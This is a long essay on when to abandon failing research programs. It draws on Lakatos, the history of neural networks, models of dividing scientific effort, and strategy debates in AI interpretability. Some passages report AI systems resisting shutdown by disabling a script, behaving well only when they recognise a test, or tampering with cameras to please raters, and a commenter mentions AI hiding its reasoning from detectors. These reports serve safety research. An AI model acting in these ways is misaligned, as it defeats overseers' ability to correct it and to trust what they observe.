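Most frameworks eventually fail a test that their proponents specified in advance. One failure is seldom reason enough to drop a framework, because the fault may lie in an assumption that has little to do with the central idea. But if researchers can always blame such an assumption, they need another way to decide when to stop.

Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, proposed judging a program by how its members change it when a prediction fails. They may protect the hard core by changing the assumptions around it, but each change should predict something that the previous version didn't, and occasionally one of these predictions should come true. Lakatos called such a program *progressive*. In a *degenerating* program, the changes only explain facts that others have already found, or they lead to new predictions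 that fail.

Suppose the bakers who trace every bad loaf to the temperature of the dough find a dense rye loaf. They could say that their theory doesn't cover rye, which predicts nothing, or that rye dough warms up faster than wheat dough as it ferments, which anyone can check with a thermometer. Lakatos also distrusted patches that make a correct prediction but have nothing to do with the program's own plan. If the bakers fixed the rye by adding salt, they would have no more reason to believe their theory about temperature.

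Programs in philosophy seldom predict observations, so they need a different test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that Lakatos had used earlier against Rudolf Carnap. Lakatos allowed a program to drift to a new problem, as long as the new problem was more interesting than the old one. Carnap had tried to build a logic for measuring how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. He kept solving problems, but more and more of them were ones his own approach had created, and he ended up with technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn.

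UDT's record is mixed by this standard. People ran into the five-and-ten problem because they were trying to build an updateless agent, and much of the later work dealt with difficulties of that kind. But the work on programs that read each other's code answers a question that also interests people with no stake in UDT.

### Prout and the weight of chlorine

One of Lakatos's examples is a program that looked hopeless for decades and then turned out to be largely right. In 1815 the physician William Prout suggested in an anonymous paper that every atom's weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, which would make sense if all atoms were built from hydrogen. Many measurements didn't fit, including chlorine's, which was about 35.5 times hydrogen's.

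Prout's followers blamed impure samples for measurements that didn't fit his hypothesis. This excuse was productive, since it led them to overturn one accepted theory of purification after another, but chlorine's measured atomic weight stayed the same. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up on the hypothesis and declared it without foundation. Jean de Marignac replied at once that Stas's experiments were exact but that the methods might still be imperfect.

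In 1886 William Crookes guessed that some measured atomic weights were only averages. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school, which included Frederick Soddy, worked out why. Chlorine, for example, has two kinds of atom, with weights of about 35 and 37, that chemists cannot tell apart by their reactions. About 76% are the lighter kind, so the average is 0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5. Soddy compared the old precision measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

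Lakatos concluded that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's program. That seems too strong. The solution came from a distant line of research, and as Lakatos remarked, Prout's followers never thought of trying to separate the atoms physically, with a powerful centrifuge for instance. A chemist who abandoned the program when Stas did, in 1860, and returned to it in 1910 would have missed some improvements in purification, but not the discovery that saved the hypothesis. Lakatos also tidied up the history. He admitted in a footnote that Prout had in fact denied any anomalies existed and had claimed that chlorine weighed exactly 36.

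### Feyerabend asks for a time limit

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, objected that nobody could use this account to make a decision. A program that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long recovery, so the standards can guide a decision only if they come with a time limit. Lakatos gave none, and Feyerabend called the standards "verbal ornaments". Any limit would have been hard to defend. Even a 50-year limit would have meant dropping Prout's program in 1865, about 45 years too soon.

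A case from psychology supports Feyerabend. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the environmental program for explaining differences in average IQ between groups was degenerating compared with the hereditarian one. In 1987 James Flynn reported massive differences in IQ scores between generations. Heredity couldn't account for these, and the environmental program took the lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "at least a bit embarrassing" for Lakatos's method, although the method allows for such reversals.

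Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a program with advising people what to do about it. He thought a person could rationally stay with a degenerating program, even after a rival had overtaken it, provided they admitted how badly it was doing. He wrote that taking a risk is rational, and "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk".

This is a reasonable answer for an individual with a salary. But Lakatos added that journals should reject papers from people who stay with a degenerating program, and that foundations should refuse to fund them. If every foundation had followed this advice in 1860, Marignac might have had trouble paying for his experiments. The advice also requires an editor or a foundation to decide when a program has degenerated far enough, which brings back Feyerabend's question. Lakatos acknowledged that such decisions would take common sense.

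### Believing a theory and working on it

In 1977, Larry Laudan made the distinction behind Lakatos's reply more explicit by separating *accepting* a theory, which means treating it as true, from *pursuing* it, which means working on it. Laudan thought scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but may reasonably pursue a newer one that is solving problems faster. The distinction explains how Niels Bohr could sensibly work on a model of the atom that contradicted itself. It also fits Wei Dai, who thought UDT was worth exploring but didn't accept it.

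A program's rate of progress is an observable but biased guide to when to drop it. Researchers usually apply a new framework first to the problems that suit it best, so progress is fastest when they know least about the framework. UDT, for example, solved puzzles fastest in its first year. Researchers can also misjudge the rate if they measure it with a poor proxy, as they did with sparse autoencoders.

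Philosophers have since written about what makes a theory worth pursuing. They mainly disagree about whether this depends only on the theory itself. Some, including Laurie Anne Whitt and later Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer, look for signs of promise such as explanatory power, coherence and a plan for further work. Others treat the choice as a practical one that also depends on the time, money and effort required. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already recommended testing even an unlikely hypothesis early if the test requires little of these, to get it out of the way, and Rune Nyrup has revived this approach. Jamie Shaw, drawing on Feyerabend, questions whether anyone can justify even minimal criteria for pursuing a theory.

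The practical view seems right about what to do, since a theory may be worth an afternoon's work but not a career. Signs of promise still matter because they help you estimate the work's chance of success.

### What another year is worth

Suppose a team has five years to spend. Its troubled program would take all five and has a 10% chance of working. The program will be worth 300 units if it works and nothing otherwise. The best alternative reliably produces 10 units a year. Committing to the program for five years has an expected value of 0.1 × 300 = 30 units, and leaving now is worth 5 × 10 = 50, so it seems the team should leave.

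But the team could work on the program for one year and then decide. If the team would know for certain by then whether the program can work, it would continue in the 10% of cases where it can and spend the remaining four years on the alternative in the other 90%. This plan is worth 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 40 = 66, more than either of the other plans. The trial year makes sense if the chance of success is above about 4%, compared with about 17% for the five-year commitment.

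Most trial years are less conclusive. Suppose the trial year produces encouraging results for 80% of programs that can work and 30% of programs that can't. The team will then see encouraging results 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35% of the time.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Commit for five years | 0.1 × 300 = 30 |
| Leave now | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Try for a year, with a conclusive test | 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 40 = 66 |
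| Try for a year, with a misleading test | 0.08 × 300 + 0.65 × 40 = 50 |

With these numbers, the misleading test removes all of the trial's benefit. So the decision to continue can depend less on how promising the program is than on whether the next year's work would distinguish a good program from a bad one.

The calculation leaves out the years the team has already spent, though they may have shortened the remaining work. If the program needed only one more year, it would be worth 30 against the alternative's 10, and the team should finish it. A disappointing trial also has to lower the team's estimated chance of success, which falls from 10% to about 3% in the last row of the table. If the team resets its estimate to 10% each year, it will never drop the program.

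Nobody knows such numbers for a real program. But writing down guesses helps two people who disagree about a program find out whether they differ on its chances of success, its value or the alternative.

### Neural networks after 1969

Neural networks are the strongest example of why a program in trouble shouldn't be dropped early. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University built the *perceptron*, a machine that learned to classify simple images. It multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added up the results, and answered yes if the total exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights gives the right answers, his training procedure will find one.

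For some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest is *exclusive-or*, where the machine should answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, the total is 0 when both inputs are off. The answer should then be no, so t can't be negative. Each input alone should produce a yes, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than t. Because t isn't negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the machine wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

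An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves this. Suppose both weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If the extra unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the total, the total is 1 for either input alone and 0 for both. But nobody had a reliable way to train a network with adjustable weights in more than one layer.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved much more general limits. They studied machines in which fixed detectors each look at part of an image and a single layer of adjustable weights combines their answers. Such a machine can tell whether the number of dark points is odd or even only if at least one detector looks at the whole image. To tell whether the dark points form one connected figure, it needs detectors that look at more and more points as the image grows.

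Their proof for detectors that each see only a small area resembles the argument about exclusive-or. A long figure can be drawn so that altering either end makes it connected, but altering both does not. No detector sees both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total add up. Altering either end alone has to push the total over the threshold, so altering both pushes it higher still, and the machine wrongly reports a connected figure.

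Minsky and Papert's theorems about neural networks with one adjustable layer are correct, but people drew the wrong conclusion from them. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, distinguishes these proofs from Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgment that the extension to several adjustable layers would be "sterile". Many people later treated their book, *Perceptrons*, as proof that the whole approach wasn't worth pursuing.

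The decline also began before the book. In 1961 J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the perceptron's limits, and in 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train extra layers. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford found a training procedure that worked in small experiments but couldn't guarantee it would work in general. By the mid-1960s Widrow was successfully applying the group's methods to filters and antennas instead, and another group, at the Stanford Research Institute, was moving into robotics.

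Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program could check whether a figure is connected using very little memory. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block answered that people can't see at a glance whether a complicated figure is connected either, so failing at this task doesn't disqualify a model of human perception. Olazaran uses such replies to argue that nothing in the results forced researchers to give up, and that the critics won partly because they had the digital computer and a rival approach to AI on their side. His argument is persuasive about what people inferred from Minsky and Papert's book, but the lack of a training method was a real obstacle however people interpreted it.

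In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized *backpropagation*, a way around that obstacle. They replaced the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change to any weight makes a small change to the output. The method works backwards layer by layer from the output, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, and then adjusts all the weights slightly. Networks with extra units could now learn exclusive-or. Paul Werbos had described the method in 1974, but few people had noticed.

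Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s, when other methods often did as well with less trouble. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a large network in a competition to recognize objects in photographs. The network's top five guesses left out the right answer for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They still used backpropagation, but they had over a million labeled photographs to train on and fast chips developed for video games. Today's leading AI models are neural networks.

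The paper that popularized backpropagation appeared 17 years after *Perceptrons*, and the competition came another 26 years later. No plausible time limit would have been long enough, and a foundation that followed Lakatos's advice would have refused to fund the program. Part of what the program lacked came from outside it, as happened with Prout's hypothesis and, in a way, with formal verification, which revived because proofs came to require less work.

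The program's later recovery is a reason to keep records of why programs stopped and to look again when circumstances change. It's a weaker reason for any particular person to have stayed. Widrow had a better alternative in the 1960s and took it, which was the right choice by the calculation above. People also tell this story because the program recovered. Kelvin spent about twenty years on vortex atoms, which never recovered, so people don't cite his work as a warning against quitting early.

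### Looking for a story in which it fails

Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate between AIs, has used a rule for alignment research that eliminates most ideas within days. He proposes a way to train an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the AI ends up deceiving its developers and resisting correction. One such story rules the proposal out, even if it probably wouldn't happen. Thinking of one failure is usually much quicker than finding out how a method behaves in practice.

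Suppose developers train an AI to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action, and people rate the predicted videos. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that tampers with the cameras so they show something the raters like. The developers could add AI assistants to point out what the raters have missed, but the assistants may not be able to tell what is happening off camera.

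The stories need checking too. Christiano argued against a later proposal by imagining an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and never learns how the atoms relate to anything people care about. This turned out to be impossible as described, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. A more modest version, in which the AI merely thinks in unfamiliar terms, held up.

This rule would reject methods that could fail in theory but work in practice. For decades, researchers could tell a plausible story in which a neural network gets stuck during training, with mediocre weights that no small change can improve. This problem mattered much less in large networks than they had feared. The rule makes more sense for safety, where one rare failure could be a disaster. Christiano also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, and wanted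 other people to do experiments in the meantime.

A story about how a proposal would fail can be enough to reject it, but it can't tell anyone when to stop looking for other proposals. ARC, the research center that Christiano founded, has come closer to saying when to stop. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often an AI would do something catastrophic from its internal weights, without waiting to see it happen. ARC can already estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than by running them on random inputs. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, and the researchers don't fully understand how to use that structure in even one non-trivial example. The article says that solving good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". This is more guidance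 than most programs offer, but it doesn't include the deadline that Feyerabend would have asked for.

### Two weeks at a time

By December 2025, the DeepMind team that had cut back its work on sparse autoencoders had also stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. To avoid wasting years, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers who are exploring out of curiosity set a time limit. The team's own target is an ambitious two weeks. Within the limit, researchers should find a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that would show progress towards a goal that matters. If they don't, they may extend the limit once, and should move on if they still haven't found one.

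A proxy task can be as simple as correctly predicting what an intervention will do. The team contrasts this with its own work on sparse autoencoders, which it had hoped would make any of a model's activations interpretable. In the six months after Anthropic's first major results, the team learned little about whether they would. It had improved their reconstructions without knowing how good they needed to be.

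The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one of its experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they never had to look inside the network. (Another group later found that some models specialized for coding still occasionally resisted.)

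A second example does involve looking inside a model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped misbehaving in the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it could tell they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented being tested, the rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

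Rules like these would have revealed the problem with sparse autoencoders earlier. They would also have ended work on neural networks in the 1960s. Widrow's small experiments might have justified an extension, but anyone who tried the simplest method first would have used Minsky and Papert's ordinary program. The rules can also fail over much shorter periods. Researchers on a project with Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in a model's activations that seemed to represent its role as an assistant. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges this example, but argues that Lindsey's researchers have unusually good judgment and early access to new models, so most people shouldn't copy them.

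The team allows longer limits where experiments take longer, and describes two weeks as a point to decide whether to continue. It also agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity for its own sake, but claims that too many already do. It admits that it finds it hard to tell how crowded the more ambitious work is.

### The case for carrying on

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied the same week with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal defense of trying to understand networks completely. Gao compares the simpler methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. You learn a little from each printout but can easily form a wrong picture, whereas a proper debugger may show you at once that several of your assumptions were false. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and argues that if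 you don't know why a safety method works, you can't tell when it will stop working.

Gao cites a measurement in answer to the complaint that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behavior of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, which contain more than 1,500 channels in total. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier team studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges this and also reports that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

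One commenter doubted that the goal makes sense, because no person can hold all the detail of a large network in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, the commenter argued, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. If the goal is only to have better arguments than before, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. Another commenter thought that using simple detectors gives an AI an incentive to hide its thinking, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. This commenter would call an approach promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort.

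Gao is right that a program that will probably fail can still be worth pursuing if success would be valuable enough. But the circuits could keep getting simpler for years without bringing anyone much closer to understanding a leading model, just as Carnap could keep solving problems about urns. Gao mentions a milestone, a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. It would help to show whether the work is getting closer to that understanding, but it would be a better test if it had a deadline.

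One commenter objected more broadly to DeepMind's rules, arguing that it is "nearly impossible" to say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and might never have made their discoveries if they had considered only plans that would prove useful within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

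The objection shows that a program's lack of a plan for use is little evidence against it. But it doesn't help in choosing between programs, since curiosity also kept people working on vortex atoms. Newton did have a plan for his research, though. According to Lakatos, Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going around a fixed Sun. He then let the Sun move, added more planets, and replaced the points with balls. That last step alone delayed his book by more than a decade, but he always knew which problem to solve next.

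## Why do researchers stay or leave, and how should a field spread its effort?

People who have to decide whether to drop a program are usually judging their own work. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published an experiment on how this affects decisions. He asked 240 business students to play an executive allocating a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, and others read that somebody else had chosen. All of them then saw how that division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two.

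Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other three groups gave the division chosen earlier between $8 million and $10 million. One of those groups saw the same bad results, but someone else had picked the division, so its need for money doesn't seem to explain the difference. People seemed to put more into a failing choice when it was their own, a tendency now called *escalation of commitment*.

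Later evidence is mixed. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that personal responsibility, among many other influences, tends to increase escalation. But Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no sign of the effect among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. The effect is probably real in some circumstances, but less dependable than its fame suggests.

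Schultze and colleagues (2012) found a bias that may matter more to researchers. People responsible for the first decision interpreted later information in a way that favored reinvesting, and this explained part of the escalation. A common recommendation is therefore to have one person start a project and another decide whether to continue it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this in a working organization and found that it helped under some conditions. A research group could similarly ask outsiders to review its program on a date it sets in advance.

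### The cost of changing subject

People also have good reasons to stay. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals a new paper cites with those its author had cited in recent years. A paper scores 0 if the mix is the same and 1 if there is no overlap. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were among the top 5% for citations, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away.

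This doesn't show that moving caused the difference, since people may be more likely to move when they have run out of good ideas. The team therefore looked at events that researchers hadn't chosen. Some had to change direction when journals retracted a paper their work relied on, and many others moved into research on COVID-19. Larger moves were also associated with lower impact in these cases, which makes a causal explanation more plausible. But people whose area has just collapsed may do worse for reasons other than the move.

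The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review of an earlier version of the paper, praises the data but suggests other explanations for the penalty. The rewards of a pivot may take longer to arrive, and journals' preferences may have changed. The reviewer also questions using journals to represent fields.

Even if moving caused the entire penalty, it wouldn't follow that someone in a failing program should stay, because most of the researchers who stayed were in areas that still worked. A physicist still studying vortex atoms in 1895 needed to know how moving compared with spending more years on vortex atoms, which can't be learned from an average over all of science.

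*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares the same researchers at different times and finds that a one standard deviation increase in specialization goes with about 25% more citations per paper. The gain is smaller for experienced researchers, so they may lose fewer citations by branching out.

### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). From a list of 12,935 leading life scientists, they took the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. An algorithm that groups papers by content identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists worked. The team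 compared these with 31,142 similar subfields in which a leading scientist was still alive, because a subfield's output tends to rise and then fall even if nobody dies.

After a scientist died, papers by former coauthors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise was largest for influential work, with about 38% more papers among the most cited 1%. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and within five years these newcomers had made up the loss.

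The dead scientists don't seem to have kept outsiders out deliberately. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel that reviews applications for US government health research grants, and only three had recently edited a journal. But the death of a scientist in the more cited half led to a rise of about 13%, compared with about 4% for the less cited half. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders were reluctant to challenge an eminent figure.

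Planck's remark goes further than this evidence. The newcomers worked on the subfields' usual topics, though they drew more on recent ideas from elsewhere, and they rarely overturned earlier work. The study doesn't show that the leading scientists were wrong. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics. Decision theory is more like pure mathematics than biomedicine. US medical schools and teaching hospitals employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so somebody was usually available to move in. A program with a handful of members may end when its founder leaves.

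### Ten researchers and two programs

Even when researchers judge their own programs perfectly, a field can divide its effort badly among programs. In the 1920s and 1930s most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, because the forces it required seemed impossibly large. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing it, and it turned out to be largely right. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that geology was better off for having this minority, even if each member's choice was unreasonable.

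Kitcher's model has a fixed number of researchers, N, who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. The same mathematics applies to research programs, so call them A and B. The chance that a program succeeds with n researchers is

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the limit that the program's chance of success approaches as more people join, and k measures how quickly that chance rises. To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumes that the two programs can't both succeed, so the field's chance of success is the sum of theirs.

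Suppose there are ten researchers, A has a ceiling of 60%, B has a ceiling of 30%, and k is 0.3.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |

The tenth person on A adds only about 1 percentage point to the field's chance of success, because the other nine have already brought A close to its maximum chance. The first person on B adds nearly 8 points. But a researcher who joins the program that is more likely to succeed will choose A. If all ten do this, the field's chance of success is 57%.

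Distinguishing between pursuing a theory and accepting it doesn't remove the problem, because someone who wants to find the truth will normally pursue the theory that looks most likely to be true. She has a reason to work on a less likely one only if she considers what everyone else is doing and cares about the result for the whole field.

Kitcher suggests that ambition can have the same effect as this public spirit. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone in the successful program is equally likely to be the discoverer. If all ten researchers work on A, each has a 5.7% chance of winning. Someone who moves to B alone has a 7.8% chance, so one person moves. A second also gains by moving, but a third doesn't. The field ends up with eight researchers on A and two on B and succeeds 68% of the time, even though none of them was trying to help the field.

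This mechanism fails if a program needs several people to make much progress. In another version of the model, a program's chance of success rises slowly at first and then quickly as researchers join. Suppose four researchers are enough to bring either program to its maximum chance of success. A person who moves to B alone has only a 4.7% chance of winning, compared with 6% for staying. Two people who moved together would have 7.5% each. If everyone decides alone, nobody moves, and the field's chance of success is 60% when it could be 90%.

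Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors may make a field more flexible if they can take their students with them when they change research programs. Members of a team that changes direction together, as DeepMind's interpretability team did, also avoid the difficulty of switching alone.

### Credit for being first

Scientists compete for credit, which by convention goes to whoever makes a discovery first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains this rule as a way to distribute effort. It suits problems where a second success adds little, such as finding a molecule's structure. People should then have less reason to join a program that will probably finish second. The rule works less well where a second success is valuable, for example when someone checks a doubtful result.

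Losing a real race does less harm than the rule suggests. Stein (2021) studied teams racing to work out the same protein structures. Those who came second were only 2.5% less likely to publish, though 18% less likely to get into a top-ten journal, and they received 20% fewer citations. If coming second still brings a fair amount of credit, researchers have less reason to leave a crowded program than a winner-take-all model implies.

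Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg criticized Kitcher's and Strevens's models for assuming that researchers know how many people are working on each program and how likely each program is to succeed. Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that slightly weakening these two assumptions leads to qualitatively different behavior. In the example with ten researchers, if they all believe that B's ceiling is 20% instead of 30%, the first person to move expects a 5.2% chance of winning instead of 5.7%, so nobody moves.

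In the models, researchers can also change programs without any loss, which is hard to reconcile with the pivot penalty. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) discusses how hard it is in practice to move scientists between methods and therefore stresses training and recruitment. It may be easier to persuade new students to work on a neglected program than to get established researchers to switch.

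The incentives to stay with familiar topics may be getting stronger. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a January 2026 study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who didn't, and their careers advanced faster. But the tools favored established fields over new ideas.

### When everyone hears the same news

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each program's prospects from the start. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates researchers who have to discover which of two options is better. Each tries whichever option looks better, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If everyone comes to believe that the better option is worse, they all stop trying it, so nobody discovers the mistake. In some conditions, groups whose members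 heard less about one another's results were more likely to settle on the better option, though they took longer.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose that an old drug cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but doctors don't yet know the new drug's cure rate. Three teams each try it on ten patients and will drop it if it cures fewer than half. If they pool their results, there is about a 10% chance that the new drug cures 14 or fewer of the 30 patients and they all drop it. If they work separately, each team has a 17% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all three do is only about 0.5%. At least one team will therefore almost certainly keep using it and can later correct the others. In the meantime, there is a 42% chance that at least one team has gone back to the old, less effective drug.

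Philosophers have often used stomach ulcers as an example of this danger. In 1954 Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from over a thousand patients, and for decades hardly anyone looked for a bacterial cause. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found one in the 1980s. But medical papers from the decade before Palmer's study suggest that most researchers had already given up on bacteria, so the rapid spread of his result probably didn't cause them to stop looking.

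Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the settings of the simulations and found that less communication helps only in a narrow range of hard cases, where groups are small, data are scarce and the options are almost equally good. In the drug example, if each team tries the new drug on 100 patients instead of ten, the pooled result will mislead them only about one time in 5,000, so working separately can prevent very few mistakes. Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", because it does harm in many realistic conditions and rarely helps much.

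*Transient diversity*, in which a group keeps testing several options for a while before settling on one, does seem to help across a wide range of conditions. Groups can achieve it without keeping secrets. In some more recent simulations, groups did better when members copied any colleague who was doing better than they were than when everyone copied the best performer, because copying the best performer reduced the variety too quickly.

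But Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever sustains a minority view can also delay agreement on a theory that is already successful. A funder could limit this delay by openly paying a few people to continue with the less popular program while everyone shares results.

### Programs that fail together

Kitcher assumes that programs A and B can't both succeed. This makes dividing researchers between them look especially good, because B can then succeed only where A fails. If the programs are independent, some of the work on B is wasted in cases where A would have succeeded anyway.

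The programs may also share an assumption. Suppose that both depend on an idea with a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, A will work with enough effort, and there is a 50% chance that B would too. Their ceilings are still 60% and 30%, but B can no longer rescue the field if the shared idea is false. With k still at 0.3, the best divisions of ten researchers are:

| Relation between A and B | Best split | Chance that the field succeeds |
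|---|---|---|
| They can't both succeed | 6 on A, 4 on B | 71% |
| They are independent | 7 on A, 3 on B | 61% |
| Both need the same assumption | 10 on A | 57% |

In the last case, moving four people to B would reduce the field's chance to about 54%. A field can therefore have many programs with different names and still have little protection against failure. Designs for sparse autoencoders, for example, all assumed that a model's activity is a sum of a few features, and UDT and FDT both need an account of logical counterfactuals. Before funding several programs as insurance, a funder should ask what single discovery would make them all fail.

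Small fields have less to gain from splitting up, even when their programs differ. With Kitcher's original assumption and the same numbers, a field of three or fewer researchers should put everyone on A, because the third person on A still adds more than the first person on B. A deadline has a similar effect. If success depends on total work and the field has only a quarter of the time, even ten researchers should all work on A. AI agents that can do some of the research would make splitting up more worthwhile, because they enlarge the workforce.

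Kitcher also shows how urgency affects the choice between two theories. In that version, the field gains u₁ if everyone works on the true theory and loses u₁ if everyone works on the false one. If it divides its effort and settles the question, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. Dividing is better when

p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems. If p is 0.5 and u₂ is half of u₁, the field should divide its effort unless it thinks the leading theory is more than 62.5% likely to be true. If an early start on the true theory is worth much more than a later one, u₁ rises relative to u₂ and the threshold falls.

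These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured k for decision theory or interpretability. A more basic problem is that Kitcher assumes everyone will recognize a correct answer. Chemists can usually agree whether someone has found a molecule's structure, but decision theorists have no comparable test, as the dispute over the bomb showed. Where people disagree about what counts as a discovery, credit for being first can't steer them between programs, so funders have to choose how many people to support on each. The experts they ask for advice will often have chosen one of the programs years ago.
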